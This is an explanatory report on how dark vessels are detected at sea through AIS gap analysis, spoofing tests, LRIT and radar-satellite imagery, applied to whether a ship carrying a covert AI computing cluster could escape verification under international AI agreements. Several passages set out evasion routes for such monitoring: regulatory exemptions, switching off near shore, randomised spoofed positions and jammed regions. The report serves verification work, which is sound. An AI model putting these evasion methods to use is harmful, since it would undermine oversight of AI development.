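# Detecting dark vessels at sea, and whether a ship carrying a large AI cluster could stay hidden

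## Dark vessels, ship reporting rules and the compute-ship question

A dark vessel is a ship that does not appear in public tracking data. Most of that data comes from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), in which ships use radio transponders to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. A ship can be missing because its crew switched the transponder off or because no receiver picked up the signal, but very often it never carried a transponder. Coast guards, fisheries inspectors and sanctions investigators find such ships by other means, mainly satellites and careful record-keeping. The same methods would matter to governments that had agreed to limit the development of advanced AI, because a ship could carry a computing cluster that breaks the agreement.

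### What AIS sends, and who has to carry it

AIS is a safety device that lets two ships approaching each other in fog know where the other is heading. Its transponder exchanges short VHF radio messages with other ships, aircraft and stations on shore. According to *AIS transponders*, a summary of the rules by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, the broadcast covers the ship's identity, type, position, course, speed and navigational status, such as under way or at anchor. Position and speed come from the ship's satellite-navigation receiver and go out every few seconds while the ship is moving. An installer or crew member types in the name, type and identity numbers. Both kinds of data can be false, and analysts use separate methods to detect false data of each kind.

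The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, requires AIS on ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and upwards in domestic trade, and passenger ships of any size. Gross tonnage measures a ship's enclosed volume, not its weight, and a large trawler can reach 300. A ship carrying ten thousand AI chips and the generators to run them would be far above both thresholds.

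The requirement took full effect at the end of 2004. That month, IMO's safety committee condemned the "regrettable publication" of AIS data on the web, which it thought dangerous to ships and ports. Websites kept publishing the data, and public ship tracking now depends on it. The rules have changed little since. Under IMO's *Resolution MSC.583(111)* (2026), ships will be allowed to carry AIS's successor, the VHF data exchange system (VDES), in place of AIS from January 2028, unless enough governments object first. The tonnage thresholds will not change.

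The treaty's navigation chapter, IMO's *SOLAS Chapter V* (2002), does not apply to warships, naval auxiliaries or other ships that a government owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial service. It only encourages them to act consistently with the chapter where they reasonably can. A government that put a secret cluster aboard one of its naval auxiliaries would therefore break no AIS rule by keeping the ship's AIS off.

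National administrations may also exempt ships that have no mechanical propulsion, including most barges. In *MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 1 navigation* (2025), the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency says it will grant this exemption to such British-flagged vessels, and gives jack-up rigs and offshore storage units as examples. A compute ship, meaning a ship or barge that carries a working AI cluster, could use this exemption because it does not need to move under its own power. Each administration also decides how far the equipment rules apply to fishing vessels, and most small boats do not have to carry AIS.

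A ship that does have AIS must keep it on at all times, except where international rules protect navigational information. An older version of IMO's guidelines, which the trade magazine Marine Log quotes, let the master switch AIS off if he or she believed that leaving it on might endanger the ship. The standard example is waters with pirates, and the master must log the reason. The 2015 revision keeps that discretion. Because the test is what the master believes, an AIS gap (a period in which nobody receives an AIS message from the ship) does not prove an offence, even on a ship that has to broadcast.

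### Hull numbers, radio numbers and flags

Investigators rely on numbers rather than names to identify a ship, because an owner can paint on a new name in an afternoon.

A ship's seven-digit IMO number belongs to the hull and, IMO explains, stays the same through any change of name, owner, flag or type. Ships must carry it as a permanent mark in a visible place on the hull or superstructure, and again inside. It is the best proof of identity at sea, but someone has to get close enough to read it. The current scheme, adopted in December 2025 (IMO, 2025), makes the number compulsory for passenger ships from 100 gross tonnage and cargo ships from 300. A wider voluntary scheme covers smaller craft but excludes warships, floating docks and ships without mechanical propulsion. An engineless compute barge might therefore have no IMO number, and a searcher would have to trace it through its builder,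 its owner or the tugs that moved it.

The MMSI (maritime mobile service identity) is a nine-digit number that belongs to the ship's radio station and appears in every AIS message. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for radio spectrum, sets out the numbering in *Assignment and use of identities in the maritime mobile service* (2026). The first three digits show which administration has jurisdiction over the ship, so a ship that changes flag needs a new MMSI, and after about two years out of use the old number can go to a different ship. Anyone with the right access to the transponder can also reprogram the number. So although an MMSI is good for linking the messages of one voyage, it is poor evidence of which physical ship sent them.

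A ship's flag state is the country where it is registered, and that country's law applies aboard on the high seas. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, each state sets its own conditions for registering ships, although there must be a "genuine link" between ship and state. Other states generally need the flag state's consent to board a ship on the high seas. The flag state also assigns the MMSI and decides on the exemptions for barges and fishing boats. If the flag state owned the compute ship, or did not care whether it followed the rules, much of the reporting system would stop working for that ship.

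### The reports that only governments see

Ships also report their positions through a second, non-public system called long-range identification and tracking (LRIT). According to IMO's *Long-range identification and tracking (LRIT)*, equipment on the ship automatically sends its position, the time and its identity code every six hours to a data centre chosen by the flag state. The data centre shares the reports only with governments and rescue services entitled to them. The European Maritime Safety Agency's *Legal Basis* lists passenger ships, cargo ships of 300 gross tonnage and above, and mobile drilling units among those that must report.

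Governments other than the flag state can get the data, within limits. A port state can ask about ships heading for its ports, and a coastal state can buy reports on ships within 1,000 nautical miles of its coast, according to Port Technology's *Are we there yet?*. A merchant ship that has vanished from the public websites may therefore still be visible to several governments.

LRIT has two gaps that matter for a compute ship. First, a government that suspects a foreign ship more than 1,000 nautical miles from its coast and not bound for its ports has to ask the flag state for the ship's LRIT reports, and the flag state may itself be under suspicion. Second, ships that carry AIS and stay within sea area A1, roughly the waters within VHF range of a coast station, don't have to send LRIT reports, so a compute ship moored a few miles offshore could be exempt.

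### Why most dark vessels break no law

Global Fishing Watch is a non-profit that maps activity at sea from AIS and satellite images and publishes the maps for free. Its platform goes back to 2012. Global Fishing Watch's *Vessel Tracking* uses "dark" for any vessel that does not appear in public monitoring systems, whatever the reason.

By that definition, dark vessels are common. Global Fishing Watch's *Mapping Human Activity at Sea From Space* used machine learning to find ships in five years of satellite imagery of coastal waters off six continents, then compared them with public tracking data. About 75 percent of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked. The same was true of more than 25 percent of transport and energy vessels, which include container ships and the craft that serve oil platforms.

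Much of this comes from the carriage rules. In the United States, only vessels over 65 feet have to carry AIS, and only within 12 nautical miles of shore. *Revealing the Unseen*, by the conservation group Oceana, estimates that about 12 percent of the country's more than 19,000 registered commercial fishing vessels are above that length. The other 16,000-plus can stay dark all year without breaking the rule. Many fishing boats elsewhere are dark to the public but visible to their fisheries ministry, because they report through a vessel monitoring system, a private channel described in Global Fishing Watch's *Sustainable Fisheries Management Begins with Vessel Tracking*.

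Vessels can have legitimate reasons to be missing from public tracking systems, but dark vessels have "all too often" been fishing illegally, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Satellite Radar Imagery Helps Reveal the True Scale of Hidden Fishing*. Whether going dark is itself an offence depends on the vessel's flag state. Spanish law forbids switching off tracking devices without cause. In late 2023 the Spanish government sanctioned 25 Spanish-flagged fishing vessels for doing so repeatedly, with fines of up to 60,000 euros, as Marine Industry News' *‘Dark fleet’ of industrial fishing undetectable by authorities* reports. A vessel flagged to a country with laxer rules could have done the same in the same waters without being fined.

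So a searcher cannot treat darkness as a sign of guilt. It is a somewhat better clue for large merchant ships than for fishing boats, because nearly all large merchant ships have to broadcast. But if the Global Fishing Watch figure is even roughly right, a search that flagged every silent large merchant ship would still flag a great many innocent ones along with a compute ship.

### Why anyone would search for a compute ship

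The reason to look for ships carrying large AI clusters comes from proposals for international agreements that would limit or regulate the development of powerful AI. States may refuse to hold back their own AI work if they cannot tell whether their rivals are doing the same, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. In a precedent from arms control, new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible, according to Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

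Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Verifiers have to check that the computing states declare follows the rules, and that no undeclared computing is going on. The second task includes making sure that nobody has a hidden AI data centre. A compute ship would be a hidden data centre with the added advantages that it can move and can leave the territory where inspectors have access.

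Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres. They argue that covert sites may be hard to detect and that advances in distributed training will let many separate sites act as one, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow and comparatively easy to watch. This seems right as a first line of defence, because if every chip were accounted for, there would be none to spare for a hidden ship. A search at sea matters when chips are missing from the records, either because they were smuggled or because they left the factory before counting began. Satellite imagery also has the advantage that a state can use it without the cooperation of the state it is watching, and Harack and colleagues class it as a unilateral technique for this reason.

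For the compute-ship question, a "large" cluster has a computing capacity of either 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre AI chip that went on sale in 2022. Clusters are usually measured this way because chips differ widely in computing power, which makes a plain count misleading. A newer chip that does the work of two and a half H100s counts as 2.5, so 40,000 of them make a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

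The smaller size fits the scope that Baker and colleagues set for large-scale computing: thousands of AI chips, running for multiple months. A rough calculation shows what it could do. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. Suppose 10,000 of them run for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) and achieve 40 percent of that speed:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

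The larger cluster would perform ten times as many operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and even the smaller ship could exceed that threshold in about a month.

The 10,000 floor is a choice, and a cheat could try to stay below it. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of around 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large training run, and Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that such distributed training will lose little efficiency. At sea, that would mean using several smaller ships instead of one big one. Each would be harder to tell from ordinary traffic, but a searcher would need to find only one to know something was wrong.

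### Three ways a search can fail

A searcher has to detect that a ship is there, identify which ship it is (ideally down to the IMO number), and characterise what it is doing. For a compute ship, characterising it means working out that an AI cluster is running inside.

Each step can fail differently. A ship may never be seen because it sends no AIS signal and no satellite looks at the right patch of water at the right time. More frequent and wider coverage would help with this. Or a satellite may see a ship that nobody can identify, such as a bright spot 150 metres long on a radar image with no matching broadcast. More images of the same spot may not help much. The searcher needs to follow the ship until something reveals its identity, or recognise it from older records.

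The remaining way for detection to fail is that everyone knows the ship's name but mistakes its purpose. Its papers might describe it as a floating power plant or an offshore support vessel. It has a valid IMO number, sends its LRIT reports on time and continuously broadcasts its true position over AIS, so it is not a dark vessel and the methods for finding dark vessels would miss it. An operator might well prefer this to hiding, because a silent ship of that size can attract a lot of attention. To identify the ship as a compute ship, a searcher would need evidence about its power supply, waste heat, communications or cargo history, or would have to send someone aboard.

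## Finding gaps and false positions in ships' own broadcasts

A search for a dark vessel usually starts with AIS data, because the archive covers the whole ocean, costs little and goes back years. Analysts search it for ships that stopped transmitting and ships whose transmissions are false. Both are hard to recognise because AIS loses many messages from ships that are doing nothing wrong.

### How AIS messages get lost

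VHF signals travel in roughly straight lines, so a ship's AIS messages reach receivers only within about 20 to 40 nautical miles (37 to 74 kilometres). All ships share two radio channels, which together offer 4,500 short time slots a minute. Each transponder monitors nearby transmissions and picks unused slots. A large merchant ship uses a slot every 2 to 10 seconds when moving and every 3 minutes at anchor.

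The arrangement works well among ships within radio range of each other. But a satellite 600 kilometres up has a horizon about 2,700 kilometres away, so it receives messages from thousands of ships that are too far apart to have coordinated their slots. Their messages overlap, and the satellite can't separate all of them. Over the North Sea or the South China Sea, it may pick up only a small share of any one ship's messages. It is even more likely to miss messages from weak transmitters. The class A transponders on large merchant ships transmit at 12.5 watts, while many of the cheaper class B sets on fishing boats and yachts transmit at only 2 watts.

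In *Detecting suspicious activities at sea based on anomalies in Automatic Identification Systems*, Ford, Peel and colleagues (2018) sort the causes of AIS gaps into three groups: crowded seas, poor equipment on the ship or at the receiver, and deliberate switch-offs. They found that shore stations receive messages at about ten times the rate of satellites. Accidental gaps last minutes in shore data but can last many hours in satellite data. Some shore stations also provide no data at certain times of day. A ship that sails out of a shore station's range can therefore seem to stop transmitting even though its transponder is still on.

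### Telling a switch-off from bad reception

The usual approach is to estimate how often receivers should pick up a ship's broadcasts at a given place and time, then judge how unlikely any gap is.

Ford and colleagues did this for the Arafura Sea, between Australia and New Guinea, using data from more than 400 vessels in September 2014. They divided time into one-hour windows and fitted a model that gives the probability *p* of receiving at least one message from a ship in an hour, given the day and its location. A run of *L* silent hours then gets the score

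p × (1 − p)ᴸ.

If receivers normally pick up a ship in half of all hours, six silent hours in a row score 0.5 × 0.5⁶, or about 0.008. If they normally pick it up in only one hour out of five, the same gap scores about 0.05 and is much less unusual. Ford and colleagues treated scores below 0.05 as high-risk, and the median high-risk gap lasted about 36 hours. They also divided each score by the ship's own average so that a ship with a faulty transponder would not rank highest every month.

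The high-risk list included tugs, pilot boats, military vessels and several vessels with known links to illegal fishing. One vessel on the list was a foreign-flagged tanker carrying oil products, which repeatedly stopped broadcasting for long periods along the boundary between Australian and Indonesian waters. Ford and colleagues think it was probably refuelling illegal fishing boats.

The score measures how unlikely the silence would be if the transponder were on. This differs from the probability that someone switched it off, which also depends on how common switch-offs are, and nobody knows that well. Ranking ships by score, as Ford and colleagues do, sensibly avoids this problem. But the method could miss a compute ship. If its crew switched the transponder off often from the start, long gaps would look normal for that ship. If every ship in an area switched off, the model would treat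 silence as normal there. Ford and colleagues also discarded gaps of more than five days to keep bad data out of the model, but a compute ship's crew might want to stay silent for months.

Even when it is certain that a ship's AIS was switched off, the reason may be innocent. In March 2026, during fighting around the Strait of Hormuz, the Greek shipowner George Prokopiou sent at least five tankers through the strait with their AIS off, according to *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (2026) from FleetLeaks, a website that tracks sanctioned ships and reposts press reports about them.

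### The first worldwide count of switch-offs

The founding study of deliberate gaps is *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, by Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022). They used more than 28 billion AIS messages that the satellite companies Spire and Orbcomm collected from 2017 to 2019, including more than 3.7 billion from fishing vessels.

Most of the work lay in discarding the gaps that poor reception could explain. Welch and colleagues first mapped reception across the ocean by counting how many messages satellites received per vessel per day, with separate maps for class A and class B transponders. To count as a suspected switch-off, a gap then had to meet all of these conditions:

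- It lasted at least 12 hours. Over shorter periods the number of satellites overhead varies too much.
- It happened more than 50 nautical miles from shore, away from crowded coastal waters and the changeover from shore stations to satellites.
- It happened where satellites would normally receive more than 10 positions a day from a vessel.
- Satellites had received at least 14 positions from that vessel in the 12 hours before the gap.

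The condition about the preceding 12 hours is important because if satellites have just picked up a vessel's signal 14 times in that period, its transponder works and reception is good, so neither is likely to explain a sudden silence.

Welch and colleagues chose these thresholds by testing many combinations against a labelled set of deliberate gaps from another satellite company, exactEarth. The final rule had a precision of 0.86, so about one in seven of the gaps it flagged was a false alarm. They put avoiding false alarms ahead of finding every deliberate gap, so they used a combined accuracy score (F0.5), on which the rule scored 0.739. These two figures imply that the rule found a little under half of the deliberate gaps in the test set. The published totals are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, at least for the waters they cover.

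The rule flagged 55,368 gaps, from 5,269 MMSI numbers and 101 flag states. More than 40 percent of the fishing vessels in the study waters had at least one. The gaps made up 6.0 percent of the vessels' time at sea, or more than 4.9 million hours, when every gap is counted in full, and 3.2 percent when no more than two weeks of any gap is counted.

Four areas accounted for about 40 percent of the hidden hours: the waters next to Argentina's zone (16 percent), the Northwest Pacific (13 percent), the waters next to West African zones (8 percent) and the sea off Alaska (3 percent). Tuna purse seiners, which encircle schools of fish with a net, hid the largest share of their time, up to 21 percent. Among the main flag states, Spain's fleet hid the largest share of its time, up to 14 percent, compared with up to 8 percent for the United States and 5 percent for China. China's much larger fleet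 still had the most hidden hours in total.

To see why crews switch off their broadcasts, Welch and colleagues compared the places where gaps began with the places where vessels fished without gaps. Overall, the best predictor of a gap was the presence of loitering refrigerated cargo ships, which collect catches from fishing vessels at sea. Gaps also peaked around 200 nautical miles from shore, where most countries' exclusive fishing rights end. The *Oyang 77* switched off its broadcasts nine times beside Argentina's zone before the Argentine coast guard caught it fishing illegally inside the zone.

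Other gaps had more ordinary explanations. Tuna boats tended to stop broadcasting near pirates. Trawlers did so over rich fishing grounds, probably to hide the locations from competitors. That is also the most likely explanation for the gaps off Alaska, where the US authorities could still follow the trawlers through a private monitoring system. One crew switched off their vessel's AIS but left a transmitter running on the fishing gear, and its signal showed the vessel meeting a refrigerated cargo ship. Both vessels had permission for the transfer, although the AIS gap made it look like concealment.

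These results cover only fishing vessels, so the error rates may not apply to merchant ships, though stronger Class A signals should help. The 50-mile limit is a bigger obstacle. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* uses the same method and removes any gap that starts or ends within 50 miles of shore, so a compute ship that switched off its transponder on leaving harbour would never enter the dataset, however long it stayed silent.

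### What Global Fishing Watch publishes now

Several of the study's co-authors worked at Global Fishing Watch, which has since turned the method into a regular product. Its *IUU Fishing Risk Insights Dataset Release* (IUU stands for illegal, unreported and unregulated) covers 2017 to 2025 and gives yearly counts, for each vessel, of suspected switch-offs lasting more than 12 hours and more than 24 hours. Both counts also appear on the public map. A separate field counts other gaps of more than six hours, regardless of location or reception quality. That count alone is weak evidence of intent, but it could help an analyst who already suspects a particular ship.

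Global Fishing Watch now gets its AIS data from the commercial supplier Kpler and has paused direct downloads of vessel tracks while it reviews how it delivers them, according to its *Platform and Data Updates* (2026). Outside analysts can still see how many gaps a vessel had, but they may need another supplier to check a gap against the vessel's full track.

### Spoofing and the tests for it

A long gap in transmission attracts attention, so some crews instead broadcast a false position or identity over AIS, which is called spoofing. Typically the crew switches off the real transponder and sends the false signal from a separate device, as Insurance Journal's *Shadowy Russian Oil Trade Employs Fake Coordinates and Tanker Tricks* (2023) explains.

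Most of the known cases involve the shadow fleet, the tankers that carry sanctioned oil under obscure ownership, insurance or flags. Lloyd's List Intelligence's *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* describes a marked rise in spoofing in 2025. The shipping newspaper Lloyd's List once counted 142 shadow-fleet tankers in the Gulf of Oman, many broadcasting false positions while they loaded in Iran or transferred oil nearby.

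**Impossible speeds.** The simplest test divides the distance between two reported positions by the time between them to get the ship's speed. If a tanker appears to cover 100 nautical miles in an hour, at least one of the positions is wrong, since few tankers exceed about 16 knots. *Dark VesselNet* (Sharma, 2026) describes software that applies the same check to gaps in broadcasts, flagging a ship that reappears farther away than it could have sailed. The software has no field results yet, but the check is simple arithmetic and hardly depends on them. The test catches the jump when a false track begins or ends far from the real ship, but it misses a false track that starts at the ship's true position and moves at a believable speed.

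Something similar seems to happen in the Sea of Japan, where Lloyd's List has found 11 spoofing incidents since December 2024, involving seven tankers. Each tanker sailed towards Russia's far east and then appeared to move around the same area for several days before turning back, when it had really gone to load at a Russian port. Such a track looks false because shipowners rarely pay for a tanker to wander about for days.

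**One identity in two places.** Two simultaneous tracks in different places with the same MMSI mean that something is wrong. It may be a mistake, because an installer who types in the wrong number can give two ships the same identity. Global Fishing Watch counts the hours of overlap, but only where the MMSI has appeared with at least two different names, each broadcast at least ten times. That rule is good at finding two vessels that share a number, but it would miss one ship using two transmitters with the same name on both.

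Identity swaps are harder to catch. FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Water* (2026), a repost of a British newspaper report, describes a tanker and a fishing vessel that met near the British Isles and left broadcasting each other's identities. If the two ships are close together when they swap, neither track has a jump or a gap, and neither identity appears in two places at once. An analyst would have to notice that the "fishing vessel" now behaves like a tanker, or see from an image that it is far too long.

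**A made-up track is often too smooth or inconsistent with conditions at sea.** Real ships drift, roll and swing on their anchors, and wind and current affect their speed. Lloyd's List reported that over several days in November, the very large crude carrier *Atila* broadcast courses and speeds that did not match real sailing conditions. During that time, it was taking on oil from two other tankers off Morocco.

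AIS archives can record which satellite or shore station received each message. A satellite 600 kilometres up receives nothing from beyond its horizon. If a message puts a ship off West Africa but the satellite that received it was over Japan, the position must be false. The test is reliable but coarse, because a satellite receives signals from a circle more than 5,000 kilometres wide. A shore station gives a much tighter limit. A ship's operator can adjust the speed and shape of a false track, but has far less control over which receivers pick up the signal.

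The most direct way to check a ship's broadcast position is to look for the ship, either in person or in satellite images. In 2023 the tanker *Turba* broadcast a position miles from another tanker, the *Simba*, while Bloomberg reporters in Greece's Laconian Gulf could see the two ships side by side, according to Insurance Journal. The New York Times has used satellite images to show where a ship really was while it broadcast a false track.

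A false position gives searchers a specific place to photograph. If the image shows empty water, they know the broadcast is false, but they still don't know where the ship is. Someone who wanted to hide a compute ship this way for months would need a false position that nobody photographed, or another ship of similar size to stay there.

### The tankers that appeared in two places

On 27 August 2026 the Russian-flagged tanker *Pirop* broadcast two positions at the same time. One was near the Bosporus, the strait between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, and the other was about 800 kilometres away along the Turkish coast. The Financial Times reported the case that October, along with an investigation by Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London.

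The investigators found at least 12 sanctioned tankers in the Black Sea using identical devices to send false positions, according to h.ua's *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the coverage. Six appeared in two places at once. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026), a repost of a Korean newspaper's account, explains that Turkey requires ships passing through the Bosporus to broadcast, so some crews briefly switched on the real transponder and left the false one running.

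The false coordinates also never changed, even by the few metres that an anchored ship moves, and on every tanker they had frozen at 08:13 UTC. Ollie Ballinger of University College London saw these shared features as a sign of coordinated deception. Bridget Diakun of Lloyd's List Intelligence called the behaviour new for sanctioned tankers in the Black Sea and linked it to Ukrainian attacks and tougher European enforcement. Hiding from drones may well have mattered as much as evading sanctions.

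This is encouraging but limited evidence that analysts can catch spoofing. The tankers were easy to link because they shared a badly designed device. Adding a little random movement to the coordinates would have removed one of the main clues, and switching off the false transmitter before entering the strait would have removed another. The satellite-horizon test might not have helped, because one satellite can receive signals from two places 800 kilometres apart. Nobody knows how many ships with better equipment went unnoticed, and a government running a compute ship could presumably afford such equipment.

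### Ships with false positions and honest crews

GPS interference can make innocent ships appear to be in the wrong place. A jammer drowns out the faint signals from navigation satellites, and a ship's receiver may then lose its position or produce an erratic one. More elaborate transmitters imitate the satellites, so the receiver calculates a precise but false position. Navigation specialists call this spoofing too, which causes confusion. In both cases the ship's AIS may broadcast the error. In June 2017, for instance, GPS receivers on about 20 ships near the Russian port of Novorossiysk placed them at an inland airport.

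Analysts can usually recognise jamming from the pattern across neighbouring ships. Jamming affects many unrelated ships in the same area at the same time, including ferries and container ships with no reason to hide, and their tracks recover when they leave. When crews fake their own positions, the false tracks are limited to one ship, or a few with the same owner or trade. Analysts should therefore check the surrounding traffic before they accuse anyone.

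The Black Sea has had a lot of interference since 2022, so jamming was a serious alternative explanation for the tankers. But it cannot explain the six that appeared in two places, because jamming can corrupt the position a ship sends but cannot create a second transmitter hundreds of kilometres away. For the rest, the case against jamming depends on the identical devices and frozen coordinates, which are good but slightly weaker evidence.

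A region with constant jamming would also be a convenient place for a compute ship to hide, because strange reported positions are common there and an analyst might reasonably ignore another.

### How far a silent ship can go

After finding a suspicious gap, an analyst can work out where the ship could be. If its last position was genuine, the ship must be within a circle around that point, with a radius equal to its top speed multiplied by the length of the gap. A knot is one nautical mile an hour, so a ship with a top speed of 12 knots can travel up to 72 nautical miles in 6 hours. The area of the circle is then π × 72², or about 16,300 square nautical miles (56,000 square kilometres).

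| Length of gap | Radius at 12 knots | Area of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 72 nautical miles (133 km) | 56,000 km² |
| 12 hours | 144 nautical miles (267 km) | 223,000 km² |
| 24 hours | 288 nautical miles (533 km) | 890,000 km² |
| 3 days | 864 nautical miles (1,600 km) | 8 million km² |
| 5 days | 1,440 nautical miles (2,667 km) | 22 million km² |

The circle's area grows with the square of the time. After six hours it is about the size of Croatia. After five days, 20 times as long, it is almost 400 times as large, which is bigger than South America. Coastlines reduce the area, often by a lot, and in a narrow sea like the Baltic the circle soon covers mostly land.

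Welch and colleagues count only gaps of at least 12 hours, so their method cannot flag a gap until the search circle has reached 223,000 square kilometres. After 36 hours, the typical length of a high-risk gap in the Arafura Sea study, the circle would cover about 2 million square kilometres. A shorter minimum would leave a smaller area to search but produce many more false alarms, especially where reception is poor.

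The possible area shrinks if the ship reappears, because it must have had time to reach the new position. The circle becomes an ellipse with one focus where the ship vanished and the other where it returned. If the 12-knot ship is silent for 24 hours and reappears 200 nautical miles away, it can only have visited points whose distances from those two positions add up to 288 nautical miles or less, the farthest it could travel in that time. That leaves about 160,000 square kilometres, less than a fifth of the full circle. An analyst can then search satellite images already taken of that area during the gap.

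A compute ship might be slow. A barge under tow at 5 knots could be anywhere within 3.9 million square kilometres after five days, an area much smaller than the 22 million for a ship at 12 knots but still larger than India. A compute ship might also not reappear until its work was finished. After a month at 12 knots, it could have reached almost any ocean, and its last AIS position would be of little use except as a clue to where it came from.

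### Ships that never broadcast

A ship that never broadcasts leaves no gap, false track or last reported position to search around, so better gap detection will not find it.

A naval auxiliary or exempt barge carrying a cluster could leave the shipyard without ever appearing in AIS data. The tug towing a barge would probably be broadcasting, and its track might show a slow trip out to an empty stretch of water and a faster trip home. But tugs move barges every day, so an analyst would need another reason to suspect that trip.

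## Searching the sea with radar satellites and matching the results to broadcasts

A ship that never broadcasts still reflects radio waves. Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) satellites use those reflections to image the sea day and night, even through cloud, and software picks out the ships. Analysts then compare these detections with AIS data. Any ship in the image without an AIS track that fits its place and time is an unmatched detection.

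### Why a ship is bright and the sea is dark

A radar satellite sends microwave pulses down at an angle to one side of its path and records the echoes. Calm water acts like a mirror, so most of each pulse bounces away from the satellite. A steel ship has vertical sides, deckhouses and many right-angled corners, which reflect the pulse back to the satellite. The ship therefore appears in the image as a bright spot on dark water.

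Wind roughens the water and turns some of the wave faces towards the satellite, which weakens the contrast between ships and sea. Radar satellites can reduce this problem by using polarisation, the direction in which a radio wave vibrates. Sentinel-1, the European Space Agency's (ESA) family of radar satellites, can send vertically polarised pulses and record the part of the echo that comes back horizontally polarised. The sea surface returns little of this echo, but a ship returns more because the pulse bounces around its structure. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) found that these echoes separate ships from water best. The Global Fishing Watch figures on untracked vessels come from the same study.

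A radar antenna would have to be roughly 2 kilometres long to pick out 20-metre details from Sentinel-1's height of about 700 kilometres. The satellite instead combines echoes recorded at many points along its path to get the same detail as one long antenna, called a synthetic aperture. The calculation assumes that nothing in the scene is moving, so moving ships appear slightly out of place in the image.

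### Fine detail or a wide view

A radar can image a wide strip of sea or a finely detailed one, but not both at once. Miranda, Pinheiro and colleagues, in *Sentinel-1 Mission Status*, list the options on Sentinel-1:

| Imaging mode | Width of the strip | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Strip map | 80 km | 5 × 5 m |
| Interferometric wide swath | 250 km | 5 × 20 m |
| Extra-wide swath | 400 km | 20 × 40 m |
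| Wave | separate patches of 20 × 20 km | 5 × 5 m |

Paolo and colleagues used images from the 250-kilometre mode, with a resolution of about 20 metres. A 150-metre ship in these images is only seven or eight resolution cells long, which is enough to detect it and estimate its length, but not to recognise it. Even experts often can't tell a fishing vessel from other kinds by looking at such an image, according to *xView3-SAR* (2022), which describes a public set of radar images for training ship-detection software.

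### From bright pixels to a list of ships

No single brightness level separates ships from water, because the sea's own brightness changes with the weather and the viewing angle. Most systems therefore use a method called constant false alarm rate (CFAR), which compares each pixel with the sea around it. The version that Paolo and colleagues used flags a pixel when

x > μ + nσ,

where *x* is the pixel's brightness, μ is the average brightness of a ring of surrounding sea, σ is the standard deviation of that brightness, and *n* is a number that the analysts choose. Suppose *n* is 22. In calm water with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a pixel must be brighter than 54. In rough water with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, it must be brighter than 130. A small boat with a brightness of 100 would show up on the calm day and disappear on the rough one. This is the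 price of keeping the number of false alarms steady.

Paolo and colleagues set *n* between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the year, because the statistics of the images drifted. They tuned *n* so that the software would find 60 percent of vessels 15 to 20 metres long.

A neural network then analysed a small image tile around each flagged spot, estimating the probability that a real object was there and the object's length. Paolo and colleagues trained and tested the network on about 12,000 tiles, with three people independently checking each label. The network correctly identified whether an object was present 97.5 percent of the time. Its typical length error was about 22 metres, which is tolerable for a 150-metre ship but makes the estimate nearly useless for a 25-metre one.

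### What the software mistakes for ships

Rocks, rough coastlines and wind-driven patterns on the water can resemble ships, as example images in *xView3-SAR* show. Sea ice, oil platforms and wind turbines can too. To exclude most of these, Paolo and colleagues discarded everything within 1 kilometre of shore, masked areas with a lot of sea ice, and removed objects that stayed in the same place from image to image.

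Ghosts and cars also cause false detections. Ghosts, or ambiguities, are faint copies of very bright objects that can appear a few kilometres away because the radar samples the scene in separate pulses. Sentinel-1's ghosts appear at predictable angles from the real object, so Paolo and colleagues looked for pairs at those angles and dropped the dimmer one. This removed about 120,000 detections, or 0.5 percent of the total. Cars caused about twice as many errors. A car on a coastal motorway can appear more than a kilometre from the road, which sometimes puts it in the sea.

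Paolo and colleagues estimated how many false alarms remained by counting unmatched detections in waters where they expected almost none. Even if all of these were false, the error rate would be about 2 percent. A searcher looking for a large ship would therefore worry less about false detections than about the many real ships.

### What the software misses

Whether radar detects a vessel depends most on the vessel's size. Paolo and colleagues tested detection on vessels that should have appeared in an image because they had broadcast a position within two minutes of it. The software found more than 95 percent of those over 50 metres long and about 80 percent of those between 25 and 50 metres. Below 25 metres the rate fell steeply, and the software missed most vessels under 15 metres. Small vessels are harder to find in rough seas or if they have wooden or fibreglass hulls. A ship lying side-on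 to the radar is easier to detect than one lying end-on. Vessels less than a kilometre apart are also harder to detect, because each one raises the background brightness around the other.

A ship big enough for 10,000 AI chips and their generators would almost certainly be longer than 50 metres and made of steel, so bad weather would rarely hide it. But radar still misses some large ships. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, looked for 46 broadcasting vessels longer than 62 metres in coarser images and found 42. They reviewed the four misses by hand and concluded that the ships had almost certainly been there, so a single empty image doesn't prove that a stretch of sea is empty.

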